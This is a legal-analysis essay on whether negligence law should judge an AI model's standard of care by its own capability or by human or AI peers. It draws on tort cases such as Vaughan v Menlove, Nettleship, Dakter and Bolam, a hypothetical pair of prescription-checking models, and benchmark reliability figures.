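# Should an AI's standard of care depend on its own capability or on its peers?

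## What negligence law asks, and what it could ask of an AI

Negligence is the part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that makes people and firms pay for harm they cause by carelessness. Courts judge carelessness against a standard of care, the level of care a defendant must meet to avoid liability. Judges have spent nearly two centuries working out how far that standard should depend on a human defendant's own abilities. The question is still open for AI systems. A court could judge a model's performance against what that model can do, how people or other AI systems perform the same task, or some mixture of the two. The choice affects who pays for an accident and which models companies find worthwhile to build, test and release.

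Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, so it is a sensible place to start.

### Duty, breach, causation and damage

A negligence claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by falling below the standard of care, and thereby caused harm of a kind the courts compensate. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) applies these elements to the people who build and use AI. Duty is usually easy to show, because modern courts recognise a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. Compensable harm is mostly bodily injury or property damage, and courts often dismiss claims for lost profits alone. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but is not liable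 in negligence, because there was no such harm.

Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the connection between them is not too remote or unforeseeable. A developer might argue that the model itself broke the chain of causation because nobody could have predicted what it would do. Choi finds this unpersuasive, arguing that a firm that releases a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible if it should have foreseen the general kind of harm, even if it could not have foreseen exactly how the accident would happen.

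That leaves breach, and breach is where ability comes in.

### The reasonable person and the Hand formula

In 1855 an exceptional frost forced open a fire plug that had worked for 25 years in a Birmingham street, and the water flooded a house. In *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), reprinted in CALI's American casebook *Negligence*, the judge defined negligence as failing to do something a reasonable man would do, or doing something a prudent and reasonable man would not. The water company won because a reasonable man would have prepared only for ordinary winters.

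Negligence law judges defendants by what a reasonable person would have done. This standard is objective because it does not depend on the defendant's own abilities, as a subjective standard would. Choi gives the example of drivers, who are held to the same standard whether they race professionally or passed their driving test last week. The example slightly oversimplifies the law, because under the superior knowledge rule a person with above-average knowledge or skill must use it with reasonable care.

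Oliver Wendell Holmes, in an 1881 lecture that appears in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, gave two reasons for ignoring individual weakness. The first is that nobody can measure a person's powers and limits accurately. The second is that people who live together need a certain average of conduct from one another, since a clumsy man's accidents trouble his neighbours as much as a careless man's. The second reason applies easily to AI, but the first is much weaker there, because anyone with access to a model can run it on the same input a thousand times and count its failures.

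"Reasonable" also differs from "average". *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) observes that the average person may occasionally text while driving, but the reasonable person does not. For the same reason, a firm cannot defend itself simply by showing that it did what the rest of its industry does. Doctors and lawyers are a partial exception, because courts give much more weight to the accepted practice of a profession.

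How, then, does a court decide whether a reasonable person would have taken some particular precaution? The best-known answer comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor along with five others, drifted onto a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Open Casebook gives the facts as the trial judge found them: two tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, the man who looked after it, had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke away. Judge Learned Hand reduced the owner's duty to three quantities, the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable when

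B < P × L.

Hand accepted that a bargee, even one who lives aboard, must go ashore at times ("the barge must not be the bargee's prison"). But he held that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight in a crowded wartime harbour.

To see how the formula works, suppose a pharmacy is deciding whether a second person should check every prescription. The extra check costs $2 (B). Without it, one prescription in 10,000 leads to a serious injury, and each injury costs $100,000. P × L is then $10 per prescription, well above B, so the pharmacy ought to pay for the check. If the second checker would catch only half of the errors, the check is worth $5, because only the harm it would prevent counts, and the pharmacy still ought to pay for it. If injuries were a hundred times rarer, even a perfect check would be worth only ten cents, and the pharmacy could reasonably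 do without it.

Courts rarely have numbers this exact. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, lists the same three considerations as factors for a court to weigh, and CALI warns that a burden smaller than P × L does not automatically produce a finding of negligence. The formula also doesn't specify whose burden counts. An expert may immediately spot a danger that a beginner would need an afternoon to find, so a court will require more of the expert if it uses each defendant's own B instead of a typical person's.

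### Three ways an AI's behaviour reaches a court

A patient whom an AI harms cannot sue the AI. Under American law, for example, nobody can hold a self-driving car's software directly liable for its "negligence" as they could a human driver, according to Justia's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, took the same view of English law in a July 2026 legal statement. The statement does not bind judges, though Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) expects it to influence them.

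So a person or firm has to answer for the harm, usually the developer, which trains and releases the model, or the deployer, which uses it in a product or organisation. Blaming the AI will not help them much. Ramakrishnan notes that California now bars defendants from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. The AI's conduct can still matter to the case in three ways.

**Attributed conduct.** A court may treat the AI's behaviour as if it were the firm's. The obvious model is vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for a wrong done by another acting on its behalf, such as an employee. Several scholars want developers and users to be liable in this way whenever an AI does something that would be negligent in a person. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result when it held an airline liable for false information that its chatbot had given customers. English law looks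 less receptive. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that nobody is vicariously liable for an AI's own acts, although an employer may be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. Some English defendants still carry a heavier burden. A hospital trust cannot hand over its duty to patients to a supplier, and A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the taskforce's view that a trust could be liable for a fault in a bought-in diagnostic tool even after taking every reasonable step itself.

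If a court attributes an AI's conduct to a firm as it would an employee's, it has to decide whether that conduct was careless, and for that it needs a standard of care for the model.

Perhaps more often, the AI's mistake will help show that people at the developer or deployer were careless. They may have chosen an unsuitable model, skipped the testing or left nobody to review the outputs, all failings that A&O Shearman lists from the English statement. Ramakrishnan thinks the developer's conduct should be the ultimate test, but would let a claimant reach the jury on the model's behaviour alone when the model has clearly malfunctioned. A standard for the model still matters indirectly, because it is hard to say whether a firm tested a prescription checker enough without some idea of how good a prescription checker ought to be.

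A claimant may argue that the AI is a defective product, but whether this argument is available depends on the jurisdiction. Ramakrishnan reports that no American state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers tangible goods, so it applies to a car with AI inside but probably not to a chatbot. A defect claim also raises questions about care. Choi observes that most of products liability law now relies on ideas of reasonableness much like those in negligence, and a court needs something to compare a model's performance with before calling it defective.

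### Strong, Weak and the missed interaction

To illustrate the choice of comparison, suppose that two AI models, Strong and Weak, check prescriptions at different pharmacies. Each approves the same dangerous combination of drugs, and a patient at each pharmacy is badly hurt. Experts then run that prescription through both models many times. Strong catches the interaction 98 times in 100, and Weak catches it 5 times in 100. Competent pharmacists who see the same prescription catch it 90 times in 100. Suppose also that a warning would have saved either patient, so only breach is in dispute.

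Three standards are worth testing on these facts. An own-capability standard, which is the subjective standard applied to AI, judges a model by what that model can do. A peer benchmark depends on how a comparison group performs the same task, and a human benchmark is one in which that group is human, here competent pharmacists. An asymmetric standard sets a minimum for everyone and requires more of those with more knowledge or skill.

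| Standard | Question for the court | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-capability standard, on this output | Could this model have caught the interaction? | At fault: it nearly always does | Excused: it hardly ever does |
| Human benchmark, on the failure rate | Does the model miss it more often than competent pharmacists? | Excused: 2 misses in 100 against their 10 | At fault: 95 misses in 100 against their 10 |
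| Asymmetric standard | Does the model reach the pharmacists' level, and did it use any ability beyond that? | Possibly at fault: it reaches that level, but did not use its ability here | At fault: it falls far below that level |

The first two rows have opposite verdicts, and two differences between the rows could explain this. One is whether the model is compared with itself or with people, and the other is whether the verdict is about a single output or a failure rate.

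Swapping these removes the contradiction. Under the human benchmark, both models are probably at fault for the single output, because a competent pharmacist would very likely have caught the interaction. Under the own-capability standard, neither model is at fault for its failure rate on these figures, since Strong misses 2 times in 100, which matches its capability. That would change only if someone showed that the model could do better than it did in the pharmacy, for instance with a better prompt or more computing time.

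There is a good case for judging each of an AI's outputs on its own, as negligence law ordinarily judges each act. A driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist has to pay, even after thirty years with a spotless record. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue similarly in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that an automated vehicle must avoid driving negligently even if it is safer than a human driver overall.

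With a human, though, a court can look at more than the result. A pharmacist who missed the interaction because she was on the phone was careless, but one who followed every step of the procedure and was misled by a wrong entry in the patient's record was not. The pharmacists' ten misses in 100 may include both kinds. A model's miss may have no such explanation. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the difference between Strong's 98 successes and its 2 failures could be pure chance. Ramakrishnan makes the related point that when a model produces a diagnosis without any intelligible deliberation, deciding whether the diagnosis was "negligent" is fraught in practice and may be incoherent.

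Suppose a court avoids this problem by inferring fault from the fact that the model usually succeeds. Every miss by Strong on this task would then be negligent, and its firm would be in much the same position as under strict liability, which needs no proof of fault. Over 10,000 prescriptions with this interaction, Strong's firm would be liable for about 200 misses, while Weak's firm would be liable for none of about 9,500.

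Comparing failure rates avoids that outcome. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes such a test, under which an algorithm is negligent if it causes injury more often than people and AI systems, taken together, do in the same sort of activity. But the result depends on which task is measured. Strong's 98 in 100 concerns one interaction, and its record across all dangerous interactions might be worse than the pharmacists'. A failure rate also counts every miss equally, whereas Rane argues that the type of mistake matters as well as the number, partly because people can work around some mistakes far more easily than others. Finally, the pharmacists' 90 in 100 measures what competent pharmacists do, which may fall short of what they ought to do, as it does with drivers who text.

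A firm whose model rarely fails may still need to take further precautions. Suppose the pharmacy could run Strong twice on every prescription for a few cents. If the misses are independent, both runs fail 0.02 × 0.02 of the time, or 4 times in 10,000, compared with 200 for a single run. Under the Hand formula, the pharmacy may well have been careless to run the model only once, even though one run already beats a competent pharmacist. A second run of Weak barely helps, since 0.95 × 0.95 still leaves about 90 misses in 100, so the sensible precaution there is a pharmacist or a different model.

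When an AI system causes harm, courts could base the standard of care on what that model can do, on how people or other AI systems perform, or on a combination. They would also have to decide whether to apply the standard to the single output or to the failure rate. The right choice depends partly on what firms would do once they knew the rule. If Weak's 5 in 100 is a complete defence, the firm that sells Weak has little reason to find out whether a better prompt would raise the figure to 50.

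## How tort law treats people of lesser and greater ability

The firm that sells Weak might argue that its model did the best it could. An English landowner called Menlove made the same argument about himself in 1837 and lost, and common-law courts have rejected it for nearly all adults since. They do take greater ability into account, and expect a skilled person to use their skill.

### The hay rick and the learner driver

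Menlove stacked his hay near the edge of his land, close to two of Vaughan's cottages. Badly stacked hay heats up as it ferments and can catch fire on its own. According to the report of *Vaughan v. Menlove* in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*, people warned him of the danger repeatedly over five weeks. When someone advised him to take the haystack down, Menlove, who had insurance on his stock, said he would chance it. He made a chimney through the hay instead, which may have made matters worse. The hay burst into flames, and the fire spread through his barn and stables to the cottages and destroyed them.

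The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to act with the caution of a prudent man, and the jury found against him. His lawyers asked for a new trial. They argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgment, and should not be liable for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". They also argued that because prudence varies so much between people, a court should measure carelessness by the individual's own faculties. Chief Justice Tindal rejected an individual standard because of that variation. He reasoned that liability based on each person's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual" and would provide no rule at all. Juries had always been able to say what a prudent man would have done, he held, and the court refused the new trial.

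The facts did not fit Menlove's defence very well. He had insured his own stock, so he may have been thinking quite clearly about his own interests when he risked his neighbour's cottages. If the court had accepted his argument, it would have had to decide whether he was stupid or selfish, with Menlove himself as the main witness.

In *The Common Law* (1881), Holmes imagined a similar witness, a defendant who testifies that he thought carefully about what a prudent man would do and then did it. Under a purely moral test, a jury that believed him would have to find for him. But Holmes was sure that a court would tell the jurors to ask whether they themselves thought the conduct prudent. He accepted that this was unfair to some people, since a clumsy man would get an allowance only "in the courts of Heaven". A person of ordinary intelligence and prudence is safer, he added, because he answers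 only for failing to use the foresight he is capable of.

In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent and experienced driver. Mrs Weston was taking lessons from a friend, Mr Nettleship. E-Law Resources' *Nettleship v Weston* describes how she panicked on a bend and failed to straighten the wheel. He grabbed the handbrake and tried to steer, but the car hit a lamp post and he fractured his knee. She asked the court to expect less of learners, but Lord Denning reasoned that a single standard "eliminates the personal equation", as quoted in PolyU's *Nettleship v Weston 1971 (CA)*. Mr Nettleship recovered only half of his damages because he shared the blame for the accident.

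Under *Cook v Cook* (1986), a learner driver in Australia owed a supervising passenger only the care expected of an unqualified and inexperienced driver. The High Court of Australia abandoned this lower standard in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008). Chief Justice Gleeson pointed out that four judges in the lower courts had applied it to the same accident and reached four different results. Each had to work out how much of the crash was due to inexperience and how much to some other failing. Inexperience is also a matter of degree, and Gleeson gave the example of a visitor from overseas who had never driven on the left or across a desert.

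### Children, disability and low intelligence

Tort law does make allowance for children. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, the 1965 predecessor of the Restatement (Third), applies the reasonable-person standard "unless the actor is a child". A child must take the care that a reasonable child of the same age, intelligence and experience would take. Courts usually apply the adult standard when a child does an adult activity, such as driving a car.

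The standard of care also takes physical disability into account, at least in principle. American courts often quote the torts scholar William Prosser, who wrote that a blind man must take the precautions a reasonable man would take if he were blind. CALI reprints a 1981 Louisiana case about Mike Burson, the blind operator of a concession stand in a post office. Burson was walking to the men's room without his cane when he bumped into a 75-year-old man, who fell and injured his hip. The man sued the state, and the case depended partly on whether Burson had been careless. Burson had worked in the building for three and a half years and had special mobility training. A state official testified that nine out of ten blind vendors would go without a cane where they felt comfortable. The appeal court concluded that Burson had behaved as a reasonably prudent blind person would.

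Despite this allowance, a blind person must still take precautions suited to their blindness. Open Casebook pairs two accidents on Philadelphia pavements. In *Smith v. Sneller* (1942), a nearly blind salesman fell into a sewer trench while walking without a cane, a guide dog or a companion, and he lost because he had not taken reasonable care of himself. In *Davis v. Feinstein* (1952), a blind man fell into an open cellarway while tapping the ground ahead of him with a cane. He won because the law did not require him to discover everything that a person with normal sight would.

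Both men were plaintiffs, and that may matter more than the textbooks suggest. *Negligence and Accommodation* (Dorfman, 2017) reviews the cases that the standard American authorities cite for the disability allowance. More than thirty concern disabled or elderly people who were injured and whose own carelessness was in question. Only three concern a disabled person who injured somebody else. One is Burson's, which the Louisiana Supreme Court later decided on a different ground, that the state had no duty to tell him to use a cane. In the other two, the courts disregarded the disability when they decided whether the person had been negligent. One of these involved a short driver, whom a Maryland court expected to be more watchful than a driver of normal height. The allowance is therefore well established for people protecting themselves, but rather doubtful for people who endanger others.

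The standard has critics even when courts apply it to plaintiffs. Caldwell (2024) objects that it leaves disabled people doing too much of the work of accommodating themselves, and proposes that courts stop reducing disabled plaintiffs' damages for the plaintiffs' own carelessness.

Tort law normally makes no allowance for low intelligence. Under the American Restatements provisions quoted in *Reasonable Person Standard*, an adult's mental disability is not considered either. Holmes was less strict. He thought good sense would require an excuse for someone whose insanity plainly made it impossible to comply.

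### Proof, victims and choice

Difficulty of proof explains much of this pattern. A doctor can usually confirm that someone is blind. Low intelligence is much harder to distinguish from haste, stubbornness or indifference, and a defendant has every reason to pass these off as low intelligence. Holmes would have excused people for not taking certain precautions only if they had a distinct defect that everyone could recognise as making those precautions impossible.

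But proof cannot explain *Nettleship*, because nobody doubted that Mrs Weston was a learner. The position of the people at risk explains it better. A pedestrian who is run over suffers the same injury whether the driver is a novice or an expert, and he did not choose the driver. In the High Court of Australia, Gleeson attributed the strict treatment of drivers to their capacity to kill or maim and to the vulnerability of everyone near them. He doubted that learners are held to the full standard only because compulsory insurance will pay, and thought that the danger of cars probably explains why insurance is compulsory. Lord Justice Megaw, one of the judges in *Nettleship*, compared the learner with a young surgeon and a newly qualified solicitor, according to a University of Cambridge teaching note. Patients and clients need protection from beginners as much as pedestrians do.

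The choice to take part also matters. Gleeson wrote of the inexperienced driver in the Australian case, "Yet he chose to drive." Someone who lacks the skill for a dangerous task can often leave it to somebody else, and a person who is badly unfit for it may be negligent just for starting. The same idea explains how the law treats sudden illness. A driver who has an unforeseeable seizure at the wheel may escape liability because, Dorfman explains, she had no chance to prevent the consequences, for instance by taking a taxi. A driver who knew about her seizures could have taken that precaution.

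Choice is a weaker reason for the standard in everyday life. A learner has to practise somewhere, and a person of low intelligence cannot give up cooking, crossing the road or looking after property. Such a person may try as hard as possible and still be liable. In *Reasonable Care*, Dorfman (2011) states the objection that the best defence of the standard appeals to equality, yet the standard seems to discriminate against less capable people by ignoring what makes it hard for them to comply. In 1985, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed judging people who create risks by their own abilities and using public money to compensate the people they hurt.

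The philosophical reply starts from the victim's position. Suppose Vaughan had owned another cottage, next to the hay of a cleverer man. If each neighbour owed him only the care that neighbour was capable of, the cottage beside Menlove would have had less legal protection because of Menlove's limitations, though Vaughan had done nothing to deserve less. A single standard treats the neighbours as equals, and Dorfman argues that applying it even to the less competent therefore expresses a real commitment to equality. The 2017 article extends the argument to plaintiffs. The victim has life and limb at stake and the defendant has freedom of action, so treating them as equals means making allowance for the victim's limitations but not for the defendant's.

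This argument is more convincing about who should pay than about who deserves blame. Calabresi's scheme would pay to rebuild the cottages without a finding that Menlove was negligent. But *Reasonableness and Objectivity* argues that the law has always required people to meet the common standard of the community, not simply to do their best. On that view, a finding of negligence needn't imply much about a person's character. In any case, few countries have a fund like the one Calabresi wanted. New Zealand, which handles accidental injury as a matter of social security, comes closest. Elsewhere, if the law excused Menlove, Vaughan would have to pay for his own cottages.

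### A truck driver with 31 years' experience

On 29 May 2008 Dale Cavallino was driving a 65-foot semi-trailer truck through Elroy, Wisconsin. He had driven such trucks for 31 years. Ronald Dakter, coming the other way in a car, tried to turn left across the road and was seriously injured in the collision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Ronald J. Dakter v. Dale L. Cavallino* (2015) describes a trial that was largely about how truck drivers should drive. Dakter's experts testified that an empty trailer takes longer to stop, and that truck drivers learn to cut their speed by a third on a wet road, which Cavallino had not done. They also thought he was following the vehicle in front too closely. Cavallino's expert replied that driving as slowly as the official standards require can be dangerous, because other motorists don't expect it.

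The judge told the jury that Cavallino had to use the care, skill and judgment of a reasonable semi-trailer driver, taking into account what commercially licensed drivers know. The jury put 65% of the fault on Cavallino and 35% on Dakter, and assessed damages at about $1.1 million for Dakter and $63,366 for his wife. Cavallino sought a new trial, arguing that everyone on the road owes the same ordinary care and that a jury that could consider each driver's skill and training would be applying a subjective standard with "ceaseless variations". Tindal had made much the same objection to Menlove's defence, but here the more able party raised it.

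Cavallino lost. The court held that the instruction stated the law correctly and, taken with the rest of what the judge had said, did not mislead the jury. Driving a semi-trailer takes knowledge and skill that ordinary motorists lack, and Cavallino had passed tests to show that he had them.

### Two rules that are easy to confuse

The court complained that the parties and the lower court had at times conflated two rules. The superior knowledge rule depends on the particular person's abilities. Section 289(b) of the Restatement (Second) requires people to recognise a risk if a reasonable man with their own "superior attention, perception, memory, knowledge, intelligence, and judgment" would do so. Comment m treats ordinary levels of these qualities as a minimum, and requires anyone who has more to use it in a manner reasonable under the circumstances. The professional standard, in section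 299A, instead requires someone who provides services in a profession or trade to have the skill and knowledge that its members normally possess.

A truck driver who got his licence last week may still be clumsy, but the professional standard requires him to drive like a competent trucker. His lack of practice is no more of an excuse than Mrs Weston's was. The superior knowledge rule does not change this, because it applies only to ability a person has. A trucker who used to teach skid control may feel a trailer starting to slide before most drivers would notice. The professional standard requires no more of her than of her colleagues, but the superior knowledge rule requires her to act on what she feels. The court said the two rules work in combination for someone like her.

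The professional standard is based on the ability of a person's peers. The superior knowledge rule is based on the person's own capability, but it can only add to what the law requires, so having less ability than one's peers does not lower the standard.

The instruction in *Dakter* does not illustrate the difference between the professional rule and the superior knowledge rule very well. It told the jury to consider what licensed truck drivers know, but not to consider whether Cavallino knew more than they did after 31 years. A driver in his first week could have received the same instruction. Lawyers still confuse the two rules as well. Hackett's *A Review of the Superior Knowledge Rule in Wisconsin* separates them carefully in the body of the article, but its introduction calls the professional rule the superior knowledge rule.

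Section 12 of the Restatement (Third) changed the superior knowledge rule. It refers to "skills or knowledge" beyond those of most people and omits the 1965 Restatement's list of attention, perception, memory and intelligence. It also treats the extra ability as something to take into account, whereas comment m of the 1965 text requires a person to use it. The 1965 text would therefore give more support to a lawyer arguing that a model should be held to its superior memory.

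*Dakter* also left open how far the rule applies outside a person's skilled work. Justice Ziegler agreed with the result, but only because Cavallino was driving a truck. Ziegler wrote that the instruction would have been wrong if he had been driving his family car, even though he was a professional truck driver. Chief Justice Roggensack would have rejected the instruction altogether, though she thought it had done no harm. In her view, special skills matter in places where only skilled people work, such as a pharmacy or an operating theatre. She thought truckers and ordinary motorists should face the same standard because they use the same roads.

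### Why courts still call it ordinary care

Courts say that none of this raises the standard of care. The Wisconsin court, quoting a leading treatise, said that a jury may be told that a reasonable person uses the special knowledge he has, but must not be told that he is held to a higher standard. His ability is one of the circumstances, like rain on the road. Courts had already applied this reasoning to lesser ability. In *Smith v. Sneller*, the court said that a blind man owes no higher duty than anyone else, but must be more vigilant with his other senses to meet the ordinary standard.

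Hackett, who writes for defence lawyers, thinks the rule in effect sets a higher standard, whatever the courts call it. He also doubts the Wisconsin court's claim that the rule comes from *Osborne v. Montgomery* (1931), a case about a boy whose bicycle hit an opening car door. The *Osborne* court said that people with superior knowledge must use it, but added in the same sentence that its model instruction on ordinary negligence would not apply to them. The 2015 opinion left out that addition. Hackett thinks the omitted words suggest that the 1931 court had a higher standard in mind.

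He is surely right about the effect, since the same driving can be careful in a novice and careless in an expert. The label still has some practical value because it reminds the jury that an expert has to make only reasonable use of his ability, and does not have to prevent every accident his skill might have prevented. It also fits the Hand formula, which stays the same for everyone while ability changes the quantities that go into it. Cavallino knew about empty trailers and wet roads, so the danger was easier for him to foresee, and slowing down would have been a very small burden. However, the notes to section 12 acknowledge that it is difficult to word a jury instruction that keeps the distinction clear.

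Businesses can be in the same position as Cavallino. In a 1987 case that Open Casebook reprints, an intruder attacked a guest at a large resort hotel outside Chicago. Judge Posner suggested that a hotel's greater knowledge of break-ins and how to prevent them might justify expecting more of it than of a party to an ordinary collision. The guest lost anyway, partly because she made little effort to show which reasonable precaution would have stopped the attack.

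### Specialists, *Bolam* and *Bolitho*

A whole profession is often too broad a group for comparison. Wisconsin's standard instructions compare a doctor with reasonable doctors in the same field of medicine, so a heart surgeon is compared with reasonable heart surgeons. People outside a profession are not held to its standard just because their work resembles it. Oxford University Press teaching notes describe an English court that judged a jeweller who pierced ears in the 1930s by the standard of a jeweller, not a surgeon. Inexperience does not lower the standard for beginners within a profession. PolyU observes that junior and student health workers must still reach the minimum level of competence that patients need.

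Professionals often disagree about good practice, and *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) is the leading English case on how courts should judge negligence when they do. John Bolam was having electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the brain to cause a seizure. His doctor gave him no muscle relaxant and left his limbs largely unrestrained, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Some doctors at the time used relaxants or restraint, while others thought both carried risks. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in the field accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do something else. The jury found for the hospital.

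*Bolam* gives doctors far more control over their own standard of care than most defendants have. Tugboat owners, for example, cannot rely on their peers' habits as doctors can, under the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*.

The House of Lords limited this deference in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy with breathing trouble suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when a nurse called. The hospital admitted that she should have come, but said that she would not have put a tube down his airway if she had. The court therefore had to decide whether leaving the tube out would have been negligent, and the experts disagreed. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a court may reject a body of professional opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, though he expected this to be rare. He found that the opinion in favour of the hospital could withstand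 it, and the boy's family lost. After *Bolitho*, a doctor can usually still avoid liability by showing that respectable colleagues would have done the same, provided that they had a defensible reason.

### Which reasons carry over to a model

The argument from victims applies to AI with little change. The patient at the pharmacy using Weak is as badly hurt as the patient at the one using Strong, and probably neither knew which model was checking the prescription. If Weak's ability set the level of care that its users owe, a pharmacy could reduce its patients' legal protection by choosing a worse model.

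The argument from choice applies better to AI than to people. Menlove did not choose his own mind, whereas whoever chose Weak could have given the prescriptions to a pharmacist. A developer can also test a model on thousands of old prescriptions before any patient depends on it, while Mrs Weston had to learn to drive on a public road. Gleeson's remark that a person may be too incompetent to drive at all fits the decision to deploy Weak fairly well.

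The fairness objection, by contrast, depends mostly on facts about people. It is hard on a person to pay for harm caused by a limitation he was born with and cannot escape. When a model falls short, the firm that pays had other options. Prosser defended the allowance for blindness by saying that a blind man "is entitled to live in the world", and a prescription checker has no comparable claim to keep checking prescriptions. A small firm might still ask for leniency. CALI includes a 2021 New Jersey decision that spared all commercial landowners from clearing pavements during a storm, partly because small ones might be unable to do it. But that decision concerned work that might be impossible, and a small pharmacy can stop using Weak.

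Holmes would excuse a defect only if everyone can recognise it, which suggests a narrower allowance. If Weak's screen plainly stated that it does not check for drug interactions, a pharmacist would know to check for them herself, and it would make sense to judge Weak only on the work it was said to do. But nobody can see from the outside that a model catches a particular interaction 5 times in 100.

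An AI's ability is also hard to prove, but for a different reason. The Australian judges had to guess how much of one crash came from inexperience. Engineers can rerun Weak and count its misses, but the result depends on the prompt, the tools and the computing time they allow, and the firm that would benefit from a low score usually controls all three.

Greater ability raises a different difficulty. The superior knowledge rule works for Cavallino because he is both the person who knows about wet roads and the person driving, so if he fails to use his knowledge, he usually wasn't paying attention. Strong's two misses in 100 may involve no inattention. The reason for the rule does apply where somebody could reasonably have put the model's ability to use. Suppose Strong catches the interaction whenever the pharmacy's software prompts it to check for interactions, but the software never does.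 The pharmacy is then much like a trucker who knows how slowly an empty trailer stops and speeds up anyway.

General-purpose models also make Justice Ziegler's question about the family car much more pressing. A truck driver has one special skill, and a court can easily see whether he was driving a truck. The model behind a garden shop's chatbot may have as much pharmacological knowledge as Strong. A customer might mention her heart medicine, and the chatbot might recommend a herbal tea that interacts with it. An ordinary shop assistant could not have known about the interaction, but a nurse working there at weekends would have, and section 289(b) would require her to think of it. On Ziegler's narrower view, medical knowledge might not count when the person or model that has it is selling plants.

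The professional standard depends on institutions that AI models don't have. Hackett describes a 2009 Wisconsin appeal in which the court refused to treat even human computer consultants as professionals, because the state did not license them and they had no enforceable code of ethics. The *Bolam* test relies on a body of practitioners who have considered the alternatives, and *Bolitho* lets a court examine their reasons. Ten models that give the same answer because they learned from the same text are not a body of opinion in this sense. One part of the professional standard transfers easily to AI. Section 299A makes an exception for anyone who claims more or less skill than the profession normally has, so a firm that advertises its model as better than a pharmacist could hardly object if a court held the firm to that claim.

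## Judging a model by its own capability

Negligence law can require more of people with extra skill, but it rarely requires less of people who lack skill. An own-capability standard would raise or lower the requirement to match an AI model's ability. A model would breach this standard if it failed at something it can do with stated reliability under stated conditions, but not if it failed at something it cannot do.

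Ben-Shahar and Porat's *Personalizing Negligence Law* (2016) makes the fullest case for judging people by their own capability. It proposes replacing the reasonable person with a "reasonable you", a standard set for each defendant individually. In its example, a 65-year-old driver hits a child at 35 miles per hour. A court today would ask whether 35 was too fast for an average driver. Under the proposal, it would ask whether 35 was too fast for this driver, given his reactions, his record and whatever else the data showed about him. Diamantis points out that if AI systems are compared only with one another, many tasks have too few comparable systems to give a meaningful baseline. An individual standard would avoid this problem.

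To apply the definition, a court has to settle what the task is, under what conditions the model attempts it, and how often the model must succeed before the court will say that it "can" do it. Write p for the share of attempts that succeed under those conditions, and r for the required reliability. A failure is then a breach when

p ≥ r.

Who is at fault depends heavily on the choice of r. Weak, the poorer of the two prescription checkers, catches the dangerous interaction 5 times in 100. If "can" means succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, Weak can almost certainly catch it, since the chance of 100 misses in a row is about 0.6%. Every miss would then be a breach for Weak as well as for Strong. If "can" means succeeding every time, no model that has ever missed can do the task, and no failure is ever a breach. A sensible r lies somewhere between, but the idea of own capability gives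 a court no basis for choosing it. Any choice also makes fault change abruptly at the threshold. If r is 90%, a model that catches the interaction 91 times in 100 is at fault for all 9 of its misses, while a model that catches it 89 times is at fault for none of its 11.

Measuring p takes many runs. A model that succeeds on only 61% of attempts will get six out of six right about one time in twenty. Showing with the usual 95% confidence that a model clears a 90% threshold takes 29 runs if all of them succeed, and more if any fail.

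### One model, several scores

The test conditions are harder to settle than the number of runs. A claimant would want "can" to mean the best result anyone has got from the model, with a careful prompt, good tools and plenty of computing time. Researchers call this effort elicitation. The firm would prefer the typical result from the product as it ran on the day in question. A compromise would be the result with the tools and computing time that the user paid for.

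A model's accuracy on a single try can differ a lot from its reliability over repeated tries, even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models, without tools, on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The team then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. On this measure, which the team uses as a floor on reliability, the same five models averaged about 86%.

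OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best floor. Its scores at two effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers, show how much the definition matters. Astra averaged 204 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer at the highest setting and 14 at the low one.

| GPT-6.2 Astra | Highest effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 97.8% | 94.9% |
| Right at least once in four tries | 97.9% | 97.9% |
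| Right on all four tries | 97.5% | 90.7% |
| Right on all four tries at all four questions in a family | 92.4% | 74.3% |

A court that looked only at whether Astra could get a question right in four tries would find no difference between the effort settings. But Astra made at least one mistake in about one family in four at low effort and about one in thirteen at the highest, which is a large difference for a customer who needs every answer to be right.

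The table also distinguishes questions Astra gets wrong every time from questions it gets wrong only sometimes. At the highest setting, nearly all of its errors were of the first kind, so allowing four tries instead of one raises the score only from 97.8% to 97.9%. At low effort, many errors were of the second kind, and four tries raise the score from 94.9% to 97.9%. In the pharmacy, then, running Strong a second time won't correct a prescription that it misreads every time.

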